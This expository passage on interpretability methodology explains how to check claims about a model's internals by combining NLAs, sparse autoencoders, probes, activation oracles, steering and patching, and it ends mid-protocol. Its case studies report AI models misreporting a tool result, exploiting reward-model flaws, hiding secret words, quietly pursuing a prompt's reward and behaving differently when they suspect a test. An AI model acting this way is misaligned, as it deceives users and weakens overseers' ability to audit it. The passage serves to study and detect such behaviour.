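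## Checking a finding with different tools

A tool that does not use text snippets cannot repeat an error that comes from the snippets. Researchers therefore often test a claim with several kinds of tool, a method called triangulation. It works when the tools go wrong for different reasons, because they are then unlikely to all produce the same false result.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces the practice of checking a finding with different tools back to Aristotle and notes that it has rarely been the main subject of study. The paper opens with a line from the biologist Richard Levins: "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every tool simplifies and so gets something wrong, but tools that simplify in unrelated ways should rarely produce the same false result. The difficulty is showing that the tools are independent.

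### How much a second tool adds

Suppose a tool reports a concept in 80% of cases where the target represents it and in 10% of cases where it does not. A report is then 8 times as likely when the concept is present (0.8/0.1). Multiplying the odds before the report by this likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. If the researcher initially gave the concept a 5% chance, one report raises that to about 30%.

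A second tool with the same rates also reports the concept. If the tools' errors are independent, the likelihood ratio for the two reports is 0.8²/0.1², or 64, and the probability rises to 77%.

Now suppose the tools' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both tools mistake exam questions for tests of the model. With a false-alarm rate f and a correlation ρ, the probability that both report an absent concept is

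f² + ρf(1−f) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

If the two tools' hits are still independent, the probability that both report a concept when it is present is 0.64. Dividing this by 0.055, the probability that both report it when it is absent, gives a likelihood ratio of about 12. The second tool then raises the probability that the concept is present from 30% to only 38%, a gain of eight percentage points instead of 47.

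More tools may not help. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if something misled every tool in one of every 19 cases without the concept, and each tool otherwise gave a false alarm 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio when all the tools report the concept is then:

| Number of tools | All errors independent | False alarms with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 512 | 9.7 |
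| 4 | 4,096 | 7.8 |

Four tools that each independently miss a real concept 20% of the time will all report it in only 41% of cases. The shared cause makes them unanimous whenever it occurs, so unanimity becomes a sign of the shared cause. In practice, hits are probably correlated too, since some concepts are easier to detect than others, so the ratio would decline less. But even if the tools always detected or missed a real concept together, adding more tools could not raise the ratio above 15.2.

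The correlation in this calculation applies only to cases without the concept. Good tools should agree when the concept is present, so their overall agreement does not show whether their false alarms are independent. A researcher can instead count how often both tools give a false alarm on the same negative control. Among 200 controls, two tools with these rates should do so about twice if their false alarms are independent, and about 11 times if the correlation is 0.5.

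Tools with different designs do not necessarily make independent errors. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish evidence that rests on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent. They argue that the first kind is not enough to justify drawing a conclusion from agreement between methods. For example, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder work very differently, but an exam question could cause errors in both.

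*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) explains that diverse evidence is usually defined by probabilistic independence, and examines an alternative that Schupbach proposed in 2018. Schupbach treats the search for agreement as a way of choosing between explanations. On this view, a second tool is useful if it would give a different result if a rival explanation of the first tool's result were true. This suggests writing down how the first tool could be wrong, then looking for a tool that would expose that error.

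### Concepts and tools in one matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a matrix for separating the trait a test measures from the effects of its method. Questionnaires on sociability and courage may give similar results just because some people describe themselves favourably on any questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske therefore measured several traits by several methods and compared all the correlations. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, even when one method measures both traits.

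The same design works for concepts and tools. Suppose a researcher applies an NLA and a linear probe to several hundred transcripts. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Each tool scores whether the target represents a test and whether it represents danger. The correlations here are hypothetical:

| | NLA: test | NLA: danger | Probe: test |
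|---|---|---|---|
| NLA: danger | 0.60 | | |
| Probe: test | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| Probe: danger | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The NLA's score for tests has a correlation of 0.50 with the probe's score for tests, but it is almost as strongly correlated with the probe's score for danger (0.45), and more strongly with the NLA's own score for danger (0.60). The decoder may therefore mention tests whenever a request is dangerous, in which case the 0.50 correlation would not confirm the finding. To check this, the researcher needs transcripts in which only one of the two concepts is present, such as harmless benchmark questions and dangerous requests from real users.

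The matrix doesn't reveal an error that both tools make about the same concept. If both wrongly labeled exam questions as tests, the correlation of 0.50 would rise and the result would look better. The researcher therefore still needs cases where the concept is known to be absent.

### What NLAs and sparse autoencoders agree on

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether sparse-autoencoder features supported the descriptions from their NLAs and generally found strong agreement. They add that agreement is hard to measure precisely because the descriptions are often more specific than the broad concepts the features capture.

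Despite this agreement, the same descriptions contained many false details. A feature for Korean history, for example, would fit a description whether it named the right king or the wrong one. The comparison therefore supports the descriptions' themes much more than their details. To measure how much it supports a given claim, a researcher would have to compare how often features support true claims and false ones. If features supported 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, such support would multiply the odds that a claim is true by only about 1.1.

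Unlike the decoder, a sparse autoencoder learns its features without any text descriptions, so biases the decoder learned from Claude's guesses can't affect which features are active. Those biases could still affect the comparison if a language model with similar biases labels the features or judges whether they match the decoder's output.

### A misreported tool result

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a second method to check particular findings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although a rigged code tool had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before it called the tool, then relied on that answer instead of the tool's result.

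The decoder might instead have recovered the problem by text inversion and calculated 491 itself, or written a plausible story about a model that trusts its own answer.

The researchers therefore built attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active throughout the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. Opus's final answer drew on both the earlier answer and the tool's result, but more strongly on the earlier answer.

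The graphs make the rival explanation much less likely. A sparse autoencoder applies a simple operation to an activation and has little capacity to solve the problem itself, so the early "91" features probably reflect a calculation by Opus. The graphs also refine the NLA's account by indicating that Opus gave the tool's result less weight but did not ignore it.

The graphs do not test every claim in the descriptions. For example, a feature for "ends with 91" provides no evidence about the NLA's references to deception. The graphs support the claims about the early calculation and the preference for its result, but the interpretation that Opus noticed the discrepancy still depends on the NLA.

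### Replies in an unexpected language

The second case is the early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In the Russian example, the NLA mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

This check does not use a decoder, so a decoder's errors cannot affect it. It shows that "vodka" was not necessary for the Russian reply, which fits the NLA's early references to Russian. It does not directly show that the model inferred the user was a Russian speaker, because something else in the prompt could have triggered the reply.

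The descriptions also led the researchers to a more general hypothesis. The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language, as if it had been trained on prompts translated into English with the replies left in the original language. They later found training data of this kind.

The researchers predicted an unusual kind of error and then found it in the training data, which is a very different kind of evidence from a description of an activation. How strongly this supports their hypothesis depends on how common such errors are. If one in five large training sets contained mismatched pairs anyway, the hypothesis could make finding some at most five times as likely. Retraining the model without these pairs would test whether they caused the behaviour.

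The checks in the two cases still had something in common with the NLA:

| Check | What it shared with the NLA |
|---|---|
| Attribution graphs for the tool call | The transcript, the target's activations, and researchers who already knew the NLA's account |
| Edited prompt for the Russian reply | The target and the rest of the prompt |
| Search of the training data | The hypothesis that guided the search, and possibly the faulty data itself |

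Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically start their Claude NLAs from a snapshot of the model taken after its first round of fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. The decoder may therefore have learned from the same mismatched pairs as the model and acquired the same tendency to infer a foreign speaker from weak cues. If so, its mention of Russian could have come from that tendency rather than from the activation. Discovering the faulty data would not rule this out. A linear probe or sparse autoencoder would be a useful additional check, because neither starts as a copy of the model.

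### Oracles that miss the word they were trained on

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an activation oracle on a particular model's activations can make it worse at reading that model. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something might train an oracle this way, expecting it to become a specialist.

They made 20 secret-word versions of Qwen3-8B, four for each of five words. Some versions learned to give hints, while others learned to refuse requests for the word. The researchers then trained oracles on activations from these versions and a base oracle on activations from the original model, using the same questions and procedure each time. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the secret word when the target was giving a hint. These targets had trained only on secret-word conversations:

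| Secret word | Base oracle | Oracles trained on models hiding other words | Oracle trained on a model hiding this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "book" | 94% | 78% | 45% |
| "flag" | 96% | 83% | 47% |
| "leaf" | 90% | 49% | 14% |
| "moon" | 94% | 82% | 46% |
| "wave" | 95% | 61% | 22% |

Training on any secret-word model made the oracle worse, but it became much worse on the word that this model was hiding. The oracles all started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained to keep a secret, so the blind spot must have come from training on the activations. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in nearly all of the activations, whatever the training question was about. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this explanation.

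A further experiment supports the idea that the blind spot depends on the oracle's training. One target hid both "leaf" and "moon". Compared with the base oracle, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" 82% less probability and "moon" 25% less. The oracle trained on "moon" gave "moon" 55% less and "leaf" slightly more.

The size of the effect depended on how the target had been trained. When half of the target's training data was ordinary conversations, the average success rate on hints was 78% for the base oracle, 73% for oracles trained on other words, and 66% for oracles trained on the same word. For targets that had learned to refuse, the three figures were 44%, 39% and 37%, so there was little sign of a specific blind spot. The experiment covered only one model and five words.

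Linear probes on the targets' activations still identified the correct word, or the original model, more than 98% of the time. These probes may partly have recognised individual models, because the same models supplied training and test examples. However, probes also worked well across models trained in different ways to hide the same word. The failing oracles had received the information but did not turn it into the right answer. On hint prompts, probes on a late layer of these oracles identified the word about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

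Oracles with a blind spot could also be confident in their answers. In a comparison on the "leaf" model, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave its top answer a probability of 86% but gave "leaf" only 28%, compared with 80% and 63% for the base oracle. On hints, the oracles with a blind spot spread their probabilities more widely on average than the base oracle did. For targets that refused, they were far more certain than the base oracle, but so were oracles trained on other words. An auditor therefore could not use confidence to identify the blind spot.

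Drawing more samples would not have helped much either. In one test, the researchers forced the target to write a neutral sentence such as "I understand", so the text contained no clue. For targets trained on half ordinary data, the base oracle gave "wave" an average probability of 13%, while the oracle trained on "wave" gave it 0.08%. If the samples are independent draws with these probabilities, a hundred samples from the second oracle have at most an 8% chance of containing "wave". The auditor would need at least 175 samples to have the same chance of seeing the word as with one sample from the base oracle, and it would still be far from winning a vote among the samples.

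For these targets, the most useful change is to use an oracle of different origin. An auditor could use a base oracle, or several oracles trained on different models, since each would probably have a different blind spot. A linear probe is another option, but it needs labelled examples and can choose only among the words in those examples.

### Consensus among attribution methods

The experiments described so far compare only a few tools, but researchers have also compared larger groups of attribution methods. These methods score how much each part of a model's input, or of the model itself, contributes to its output. They often disagree, which raises the question of whether the method that differs most from the others is the least reliable.

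Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested six methods that score input tokens in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. Four use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each token's vector. The other two, LIME and Partition SHAP, alter the input and observe the effect. The researchers trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so no position or token should have mattered more than another. For each sequence, they recorded which token each method ranked highest.

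An unbiased method should choose all positions about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method's choices were from this even spread and from the other methods' choices. Both distances run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias. In four of the six, the method that differed most also had the strongest bias towards particular tokens. Vanilla Gradient was the most frequent outlier, and in one example it strongly favoured the beginning of the input.

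This supports some suspicion of outliers, but the detailed results for ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas show why the rule is unsafe:

| Method | Distance from an even spread of positions | Average distance from the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradient × input | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Gradient × input | 0.36 | 0.26 |
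| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.16 | 0.26 |

LIME was the second-largest outlier and had by far the least bias. With BERT on the same data, Integrated Gradient was the second-largest outlier and had the least bias. An accurate method will look unusual if most of the others are biased in the same direction. Four of the six methods here belong to one family, and two of those four are the other two multiplied by the input, so a majority vote would partly count the same approach several times.

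Kamp and colleagues also tested texts in which each of three sentences described a cause and its effect. They presented the sentences in every possible order, so an unbiased method should have chosen each position equally often. The method that differed most from the others was again the most biased for both models, although the pattern was weaker for texts without causal statements.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a consensus is more accurate than its members. They ranked the rows of a language model's weight matrices by importance, set the 30% ranked least important to zero, and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. If the ranking is good, perplexity should rise only a little.

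They combined two attribution methods by averaging their ranks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's score back through the layers, while integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path. The two methods might therefore fail in different places. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Ranking | Perplexity after removing the 30% ranked lowest |
|---|---|
| LRP alone | 830 |
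| IG alone | 98 |
| LRP averaged with shuffled IG ranks | 119 |
| LRP averaged with real IG ranks | 66 |

The shuffled version is a control because it also averages two lists, but the second list no longer indicates which rows matter. Most of the improvement over LRP also occurred with shuffled ranks, so agreement between methods does not explain all of it. The drop from 119 to 66 and the improvement over IG alone are better evidence that real agreement helps. In the main comparison, the consensus ranking had the lowest perplexity on four of five models and matched IG on the fifth.

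Removing only rows that both methods ranked in the bottom 30% gave a perplexity of 10.7. Part of this gain may come from removing fewer rows, since the two bottom-30% sets only partly overlap. A rule based on rows that only LRP selected gave a perplexity of 28, again lower than the consensus. A simple average can therefore discard information that only one method detects.

Eswar and colleagues also found that repeatability did not predict accuracy. A ranking by average activation barely changed when they used 128 texts instead of eight (rank correlation 0.994), yet removing its lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity to about 140,000. LRP's ranking was less stable (0.913), but removing its lowest-ranked rows did far less damage.

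### When tools disagree

If one tool reports a concept and another does not, the first may have given a false alarm or the second may be unable to detect the concept. How much the second tool's silence counts depends on its hit rate h and false-alarm rate f. The likelihood ratio for silence is

(1−h)/(1−f)

Suppose one tool reports a concept and a second does not, and both have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The first result has a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.8/0.1) in favor of the concept being present, and the second has a ratio of 0.22 (0.2/0.9). If the tools' errors are independent, the combined ratio is 1.8. But if the second tool can't express the concept and reports it 10% of the time whether or not it is present, its result has a ratio of 1 and the combined ratio stays at 8. Counting each result as one vote would wrongly make this a tie.

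Tools have different reasons for missing a concept:

| Tool | Why it might miss a concept that is present |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | It has no feature for the concept |
| Linear probe | The target does not store the concept in a form that a weighted sum can detect |
| NLA | The decoder cannot put the concept into words, or describes something else |
| Activation oracle | Training taught it not to report the concept |
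| Asking the target directly | The target answers dishonestly |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a possible example of the third problem. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations. They also compare NLAs with asking the target whether a transcript came from an evaluation. The target might lie, but it might also work out the answer only when asked. In that case, the target could be right to answer yes and the NLA's explanation could be right not to mention an evaluation, because the two methods examine different moments.

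A tool's training data can leave it unable to report a concept, as an audit of an altered Claude Haiku 3.5 shows. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models. Investigating agents used either an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, both trained on general data that didn't include the documents about those flaws. The NLA helped agents connect the model's odd behaviour to known flaws in reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the underlying idea. Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues had found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the relevant documents. The missing feature in the later audit was therefore only weak evidence against the NLA's account.

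When a tool does not mention a concept, the best way to interpret the result is to test the tool on cases where the concept is known to be present. This positive control should use the same concept, layer and type of text as the audit. For the altered Haiku, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned the specific habits. Earlier researchers had also found no features for reward-model bias in the later layers, so the NLAs at both depths could have been accurate about their own layers.

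## Changing the model's state to test an explanation

Researchers can create a positive control by changing the target's activations. This is a causal intervention, in which they change the target's state or input and check whether something else changes as they predicted.

In what can be called an explanation test, researchers change the state and check whether new explanations change with it. In a behaviour test, they change the state in the way an explanation suggests and check whether the target acts differently. The two tests expose different errors:

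| Error that all the explanations share | Explanation test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder makes the claim whatever the activation | Exposes it, because the claim does not change | Can miss it, because the change may steer the target even if the claim was false |
| The decoder reports a cue that usually accompanies the state | Exposes it only if the state changes and the cue does not | Exposes it only if the cue and the state lead to different behaviour |
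| The decoder correctly reports something the target does not use | Misses it | Exposes it, because the behaviour does not change |

Suppose a decoder's rate of mentioning tests is

rate = b + s·m + g·c

where m is how strongly the target represents a test, c is how test-like the text looks, and b is a constant bias. The difference between two conditions is then

s·(m₁ − m₂) + g·(c₁ − c₂)

The constant b cancels, so a decoder that mentions tests too often on every input can still give a correct difference. But the bias g does not cancel if the manipulation changes the text's appearance. A decoder with s = 0, which does not respond to what the target represents, would mention tests less often after a researcher made the text look less like a test.

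### Steering and more realistic prompts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure of evaluation awareness, which flags a transcript if any of 50 descriptions refers to testing. They steered Claude Opus 4.6 by adding a vector to its activations at every layer while it ran. They built the vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a matching prompt that said the model was being tested. They used strengths of +0.1 and −0.1, where a strength of 1 would make the vector as long as an average activation at the middle layer. These strengths generally kept the responses coherent.

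On all six evaluations, positive steering raised the share of flagged transcripts and negative steering lowered it. These included MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam-style questions on which Opus did not write about being tested. If steering had no effect, the rates under negative, zero and positive steering would fall in this order one time in six, so the chance of it happening on six independent evaluations is about 1 in 47,000. The researchers also re-analysed an earlier audit that had steered Opus away from awareness on nine evaluations. Six showed almost no awareness even without steering. On the other three, the flagged share and the share of transcripts that openly mentioned a test both fell steadily as steering grew stronger.

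These results show that how often the decoder mentions tests depends on the activation. They are weaker evidence about normal runs, because the vector was added to every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The decoder may have described the added vector, which came from a prompt about testing. That would show that the decoder can put the concept into words, but not that Opus represents it without steering.

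Steering can also change the text a model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered several models in a similar way on 1,000 prompts and found that they wrote more about being evaluated, though the size of the increase varied by model. A decoder could pick up such remarks through text inversion. This objection applies less to the results on MMLU and GPQA Diamond.

For eleven evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead had Claude rewrite the user's prompts to be more realistic. One original prompt was a multiple-choice question about which of four compounds matched some laboratory measurements. In the new version, the user had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of the four it was. The flagged share was lower or unchanged on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise and some rates were too low to fall much further.

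The rewriting removed both the exam format and the appearance of a test. A decoder that calls any lettered question a benchmark would produce the same drop, regardless of what Opus represented. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* extends this objection to steering. If the state encoded artificiality or benchmark formatting instead of a belief about being tested, it would respond to the same manipulations in the same way.

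To test whether the decoder is describing a prompt's format or its purpose, a researcher could vary the two independently. In one prompt, a student could ask for help with a multiple-choice exam question. In another, an evaluator could announce a test and then ask a casually worded question. If the decoder mentioned testing for the student's prompt but not for the evaluator's, it would be describing the format.

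Because the measure is not calibrated, these results concern only the direction of change. If the target's suspicion that it was being tested actually fell from 60% to 30%, a measure that fell from 10% to 5% would pass, and so would one that fell from 90% to 20%. A larger drop in the measure on one evaluation than on another therefore does not show that suspicion fell further there.

A smaller test of an activation oracle came closer to holding the text constant. Researchers steered a Qwen3 model with a vector for "pirate" at strengths from 0 to 1, and at each strength asked the oracle five questions, such as "What is the model thinking about?" At 0.15, the model's text was nearly identical to its normal output, and the oracle detected a change that a language model reading only the text did not. At 0.5, the text had fully changed. At 1, the model wrote only a string of fours and the oracle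 returned empty answers.

Text inversion cannot easily explain the result at 0.15. But the test covers one vivid concept that the researchers inserted, so it shows that the oracle can detect a foreign direction without showing whether it can read subtler states that arise on their own. One of the other questions also encouraged a yes answer by asking whether the model was behaving strangely.

### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

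Behaviour tests with an NLA start from the text it produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Opus normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then used the reconstructor to turn both the original and the edited description into activations.

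If R is the reconstructor, the difference between the rebuilt activations is

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They added this direction to the target's activation h at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The last factor has length 1, so the added vector is α times as long as the activation. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

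Dividing by ‖Δ‖ discards the size of the change the edit made. For example, Denamganaï's one-token edit to another NLA's description moved the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, or 0.028 times its length. Steering along that direction at α = 0.5 would make the change about 18 times larger. Successful steering therefore shows that the direction can influence the target, but doesn't show that a change as small as the edit's would.

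The gap can be even wider with other steering vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied vectors intended to make a model switch tasks. They were about 77 times as long as the median natural change in activations for a Qwen model and 26 times as long for a Llama model.

A more basic problem is that the test is circular, because the NLA supplied the claim about the rabbit and its reconstructor supplied the vector used to test it. The reconstructor is a language model that has just read the word "mouse" many times, so its output may promote that word in any context. The target could then write "mouse" even if it never planned to write "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

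Their next experiment handles this problem better. They asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions said that even numbers were rewarded, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the differences over five sampled descriptions to build a vector, which they added at a single token of the system prompt. They repeated the procedure ten times with new samples.

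The edited vector raised the rate of odd numbers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Merely promoting the word "penalty" would not explain this, because the edit included neither "odd" nor "even". The target had to combine the changed information with the rest of the prompt.

This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the vector may carry the content of the edit, so that Opus responds as if a prompt had told it that even numbers are penalized. The state at that token could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, and the vector would have the same effect in each case.

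The increase in odd numbers has another possible explanation. Opus always gives an odd number when the formula is not in its system prompt, so a vector that only erased the information about the reward would also produce more odd numbers. The researchers could test this by editing the descriptions to omit the reward altogether. If the resulting vector worked equally well, the word "penalty" would have contributed nothing.

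A random vector is a weak control here because a random direction is unlikely to affect the reward information at all. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* measures a vector's effect on a scale where 1 is the effect of inserting the real activations for the intended task at all later layers. In the Qwen model, the vector for the intended task scored 0.544, while a vector of the same length for a different task scored 0.665. In the Llama model, the vector for another task had almost no effect, so whether the direction matters has to be checked for each model.

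Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that small changes to the prompt or the size of the reward in the reward experiment can switch Opus between odd and even numbers, and that the set-up did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface, where the sampling settings differ. The ten repetitions measure how much the result varies between sampled descriptions, but not how much it would vary between prompts.

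### When patching fails

Direct patching avoids the arbitrary strength α. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description and scaled to the original activation's length, rather than adding a direction. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5 when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

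The failure on Opus does not show that the description was wrong. The plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may not have rebuilt it well enough. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, inserting the real activation for another task at a single layer had an effect of 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama, compared with 1 for inserting it at all later layers. A rebuilt activation can therefore also fail when it is inserted at only one layer.

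When a patch works, the researcher still has to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of reconstruction error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders by passing activations through the autoencoder unedited and using the result as the baseline. For an NLA, the equivalent is to insert the activation rebuilt from the original description. If this alone changed the rhyme, the researcher could not attribute the change to the edit.

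Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used edited descriptions to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, which often stops to check its work. At 35 such points in one piece of reasoning, Vitenko replaced the part of the NLA's description that predicted the next words with a prediction that the solution would continue. Adding the average direction from these edits at paragraph breaks shortened the output on 1,319 school mathematics problems by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points.

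The edit clearly affected behaviour, but this does not show that the descriptions are accurate. In a nearly identical rebuild of the direction, one description quoted a sentence that did not appear in the reasoning. Vitenko also notes that the experiment did not include hand-written texts without the decoder's explanation. If those had worked as well, the decoder's reading of the activation would have been unnecessary.

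The wording of the edits did not reliably predict their effect either. Vitenko made another direction by editing the descriptions to predict "Wait, let me double-check that," but this direction did not add doubt to the model's reasoning. Reversing the direction that encouraged the model to continue did add doubt.

### A model trained to signal a hidden belief

In experiments on evaluation awareness, researchers normally do not know whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) when it recognises a test, which provides an approximate label. They first fine-tuned the model on about 164,000 invented documents about a company called Guild AI, whose X100 models use the sign in this way. The model learned the rule but reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers then used another language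 model to remove these remarks from the reasoning, and trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions.

They checked the label by changing what the system prompt said about the situation, and separately by steering. The table shows how often the sign appeared:

| Condition | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real user chats (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told only that it is an X100 model | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
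| Also told that it is being evaluated | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Also told that it is not being evaluated | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Steered toward evaluation | 99.9% | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| Steered toward deployment | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The exam questions were the same in every condition, so their format alone cannot explain the drop from 99.7% to 0.1%. The model does respond to what it is told about evaluation. But the label is imperfect, since in tool-use tasks the sign appeared in at most 6.3% of cases even after the model was told it was being evaluated, probably because these tasks differ so much from its training data.

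The researchers built their detection tools on the original Qwen model, so the tools had no information about the sign's new meaning. Besides the activation oracle, they tested ten linear probes and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation inclines the model to write later. These are the best median results on four datasets, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Tool | Separation of cases with and without the sign |
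|---|---|
| Jacobian Lens | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

Twelve neutral directions were scored at the same token as the probe, and the 95th percentile of their scores had a median of 0.692 across the datasets, higher than the best probe's score. This standard is somewhat harsh, because a different neutral direction can do well on each dataset. Still, someone who tries ten probes and reports the best should expect a score above 0.5 by luck alone. The Jacobian Lens also benefited from choosing the best of many versions, and on one of the four datasets it did no better than guessing.

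Donnelly and colleagues made one direction from 16 pairs of phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Steering with it changed the use of the sign more effectively than the alternatives did, but it was a poor detector, with a median score of 0.485 as a probe at the same token. A direction can therefore control a behaviour without being a reliable way to detect whether the relevant state is present in an ordinary run.

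These tests used one model and one training recipe. Detection should be easier here than in a model that conceals its suspicion completely, because the visible sign partly reveals the model's awareness and that awareness mostly follows conspicuous cues. The researchers did not test an NLA, and they scored each tool within one system prompt at a time. Comparing a tool's output on the same exam question with and without the statement "You are not currently being evaluated" would show whether the output follows the change in the model's state or the format of the question. The tool might still recover the statement itself, so this comparison would be a stronger test of errors about format than of text inversion.

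### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort claims about a model's internal workings by the evidence they need. The lowest level covers associations in observed data, the middle covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one.

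Applied to the experiments above, the levels look like this:

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Descriptions mention tests more often on evaluations than in ordinary use | Association: compare the two rates |
| Steering toward "test" makes descriptions mention tests more often | Intervention: steer the target and read new descriptions |
| The edited direction changes which numbers Opus gives | Intervention: steer the target and record its answers |
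| In this conversation, Opus refused because it suspected a test | Counterfactual: establish what it would have done in the same run without the suspicion |

The counterfactual is easier to approximate with a language model than in medicine, because a researcher can repeat a run with the same text and random draws. The researcher still has to specify what else stays fixed when the suspicion is removed. If the vector used to remove it also made the model less cautious, the researcher would be measuring the combined effect of both changes.

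Joshi and colleagues discuss steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's internal state to change its behavior. If a vector reliably makes the model more polite, the researcher can control politeness but has not shown that the model has an internal variable for politeness that it normally uses. The vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. The evidence for such a variable would be stronger if the vector affected little else and worked on new kinds of text.

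Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the reward experiment as evidence that the NLA captures a latent belief "upstream of its choice". By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, the experiment supports the narrower claim that editing the direction changes the model's choice on that prompt. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, though they add that this may partly reflect how the field usually words its claims.

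### A protocol for one pooled claim

Suppose an auditor has 40 conversations with a homework assistant in which nobody states the user's age. The auditor samples 20 NLA descriptions per conversation, and 70% of the descriptions refer to the user as a child. The auditor now wants to test whether the target represents these users as children and adjusts its replies accordingly.

The auditor first writes down a prediction that weakening the representation of a child will lower the rate of such descriptions by at least 20 percentage points and make the assistant less likely to suggest asking a parent. The auditor also fixes the layer, the tokens, the strength of the vector and the grading instructions, after testing them on separate conversations. Otherwise the auditor could easily keep adjusting the strength until the expected result appears.

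The vector should come from a source other than the NLA, so that the decoder isn't tested with a vector its own reconstructor supplied. The auditor can subtract the activations for prompts that describe an adult user from those for matching prompts that describe a child, then steer in the opposite direction.

The auditor holds the text constant by feeding the target the saved conversation, including its original reply, instead of letting it write a new one. The auditor adds the vector only at the tokens of the user's message and decodes activations from the reply. Any change in those activations has passed through the target's own processing, so the decoder can't succeed by describing the added vector directly.

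Each conversation also needs control runs with vectors of the same length. Nineteen of these use random directions to measure how much any disturbance of that size changes the descriptions. As with the 19 secret-word controls, the "child" direction could still rank first by chance one time in twenty. Another control uses the direction for a related concept, such as "student", to test whether the effect is specific to age.

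The grader then receives all the descriptions in random order, without the conversation or the condition, and records whether each one says that the user is a child. For the behaviour test, the auditor keeps the vector in place, lets the target write new replies, and has them graded in the same way. The results might be:

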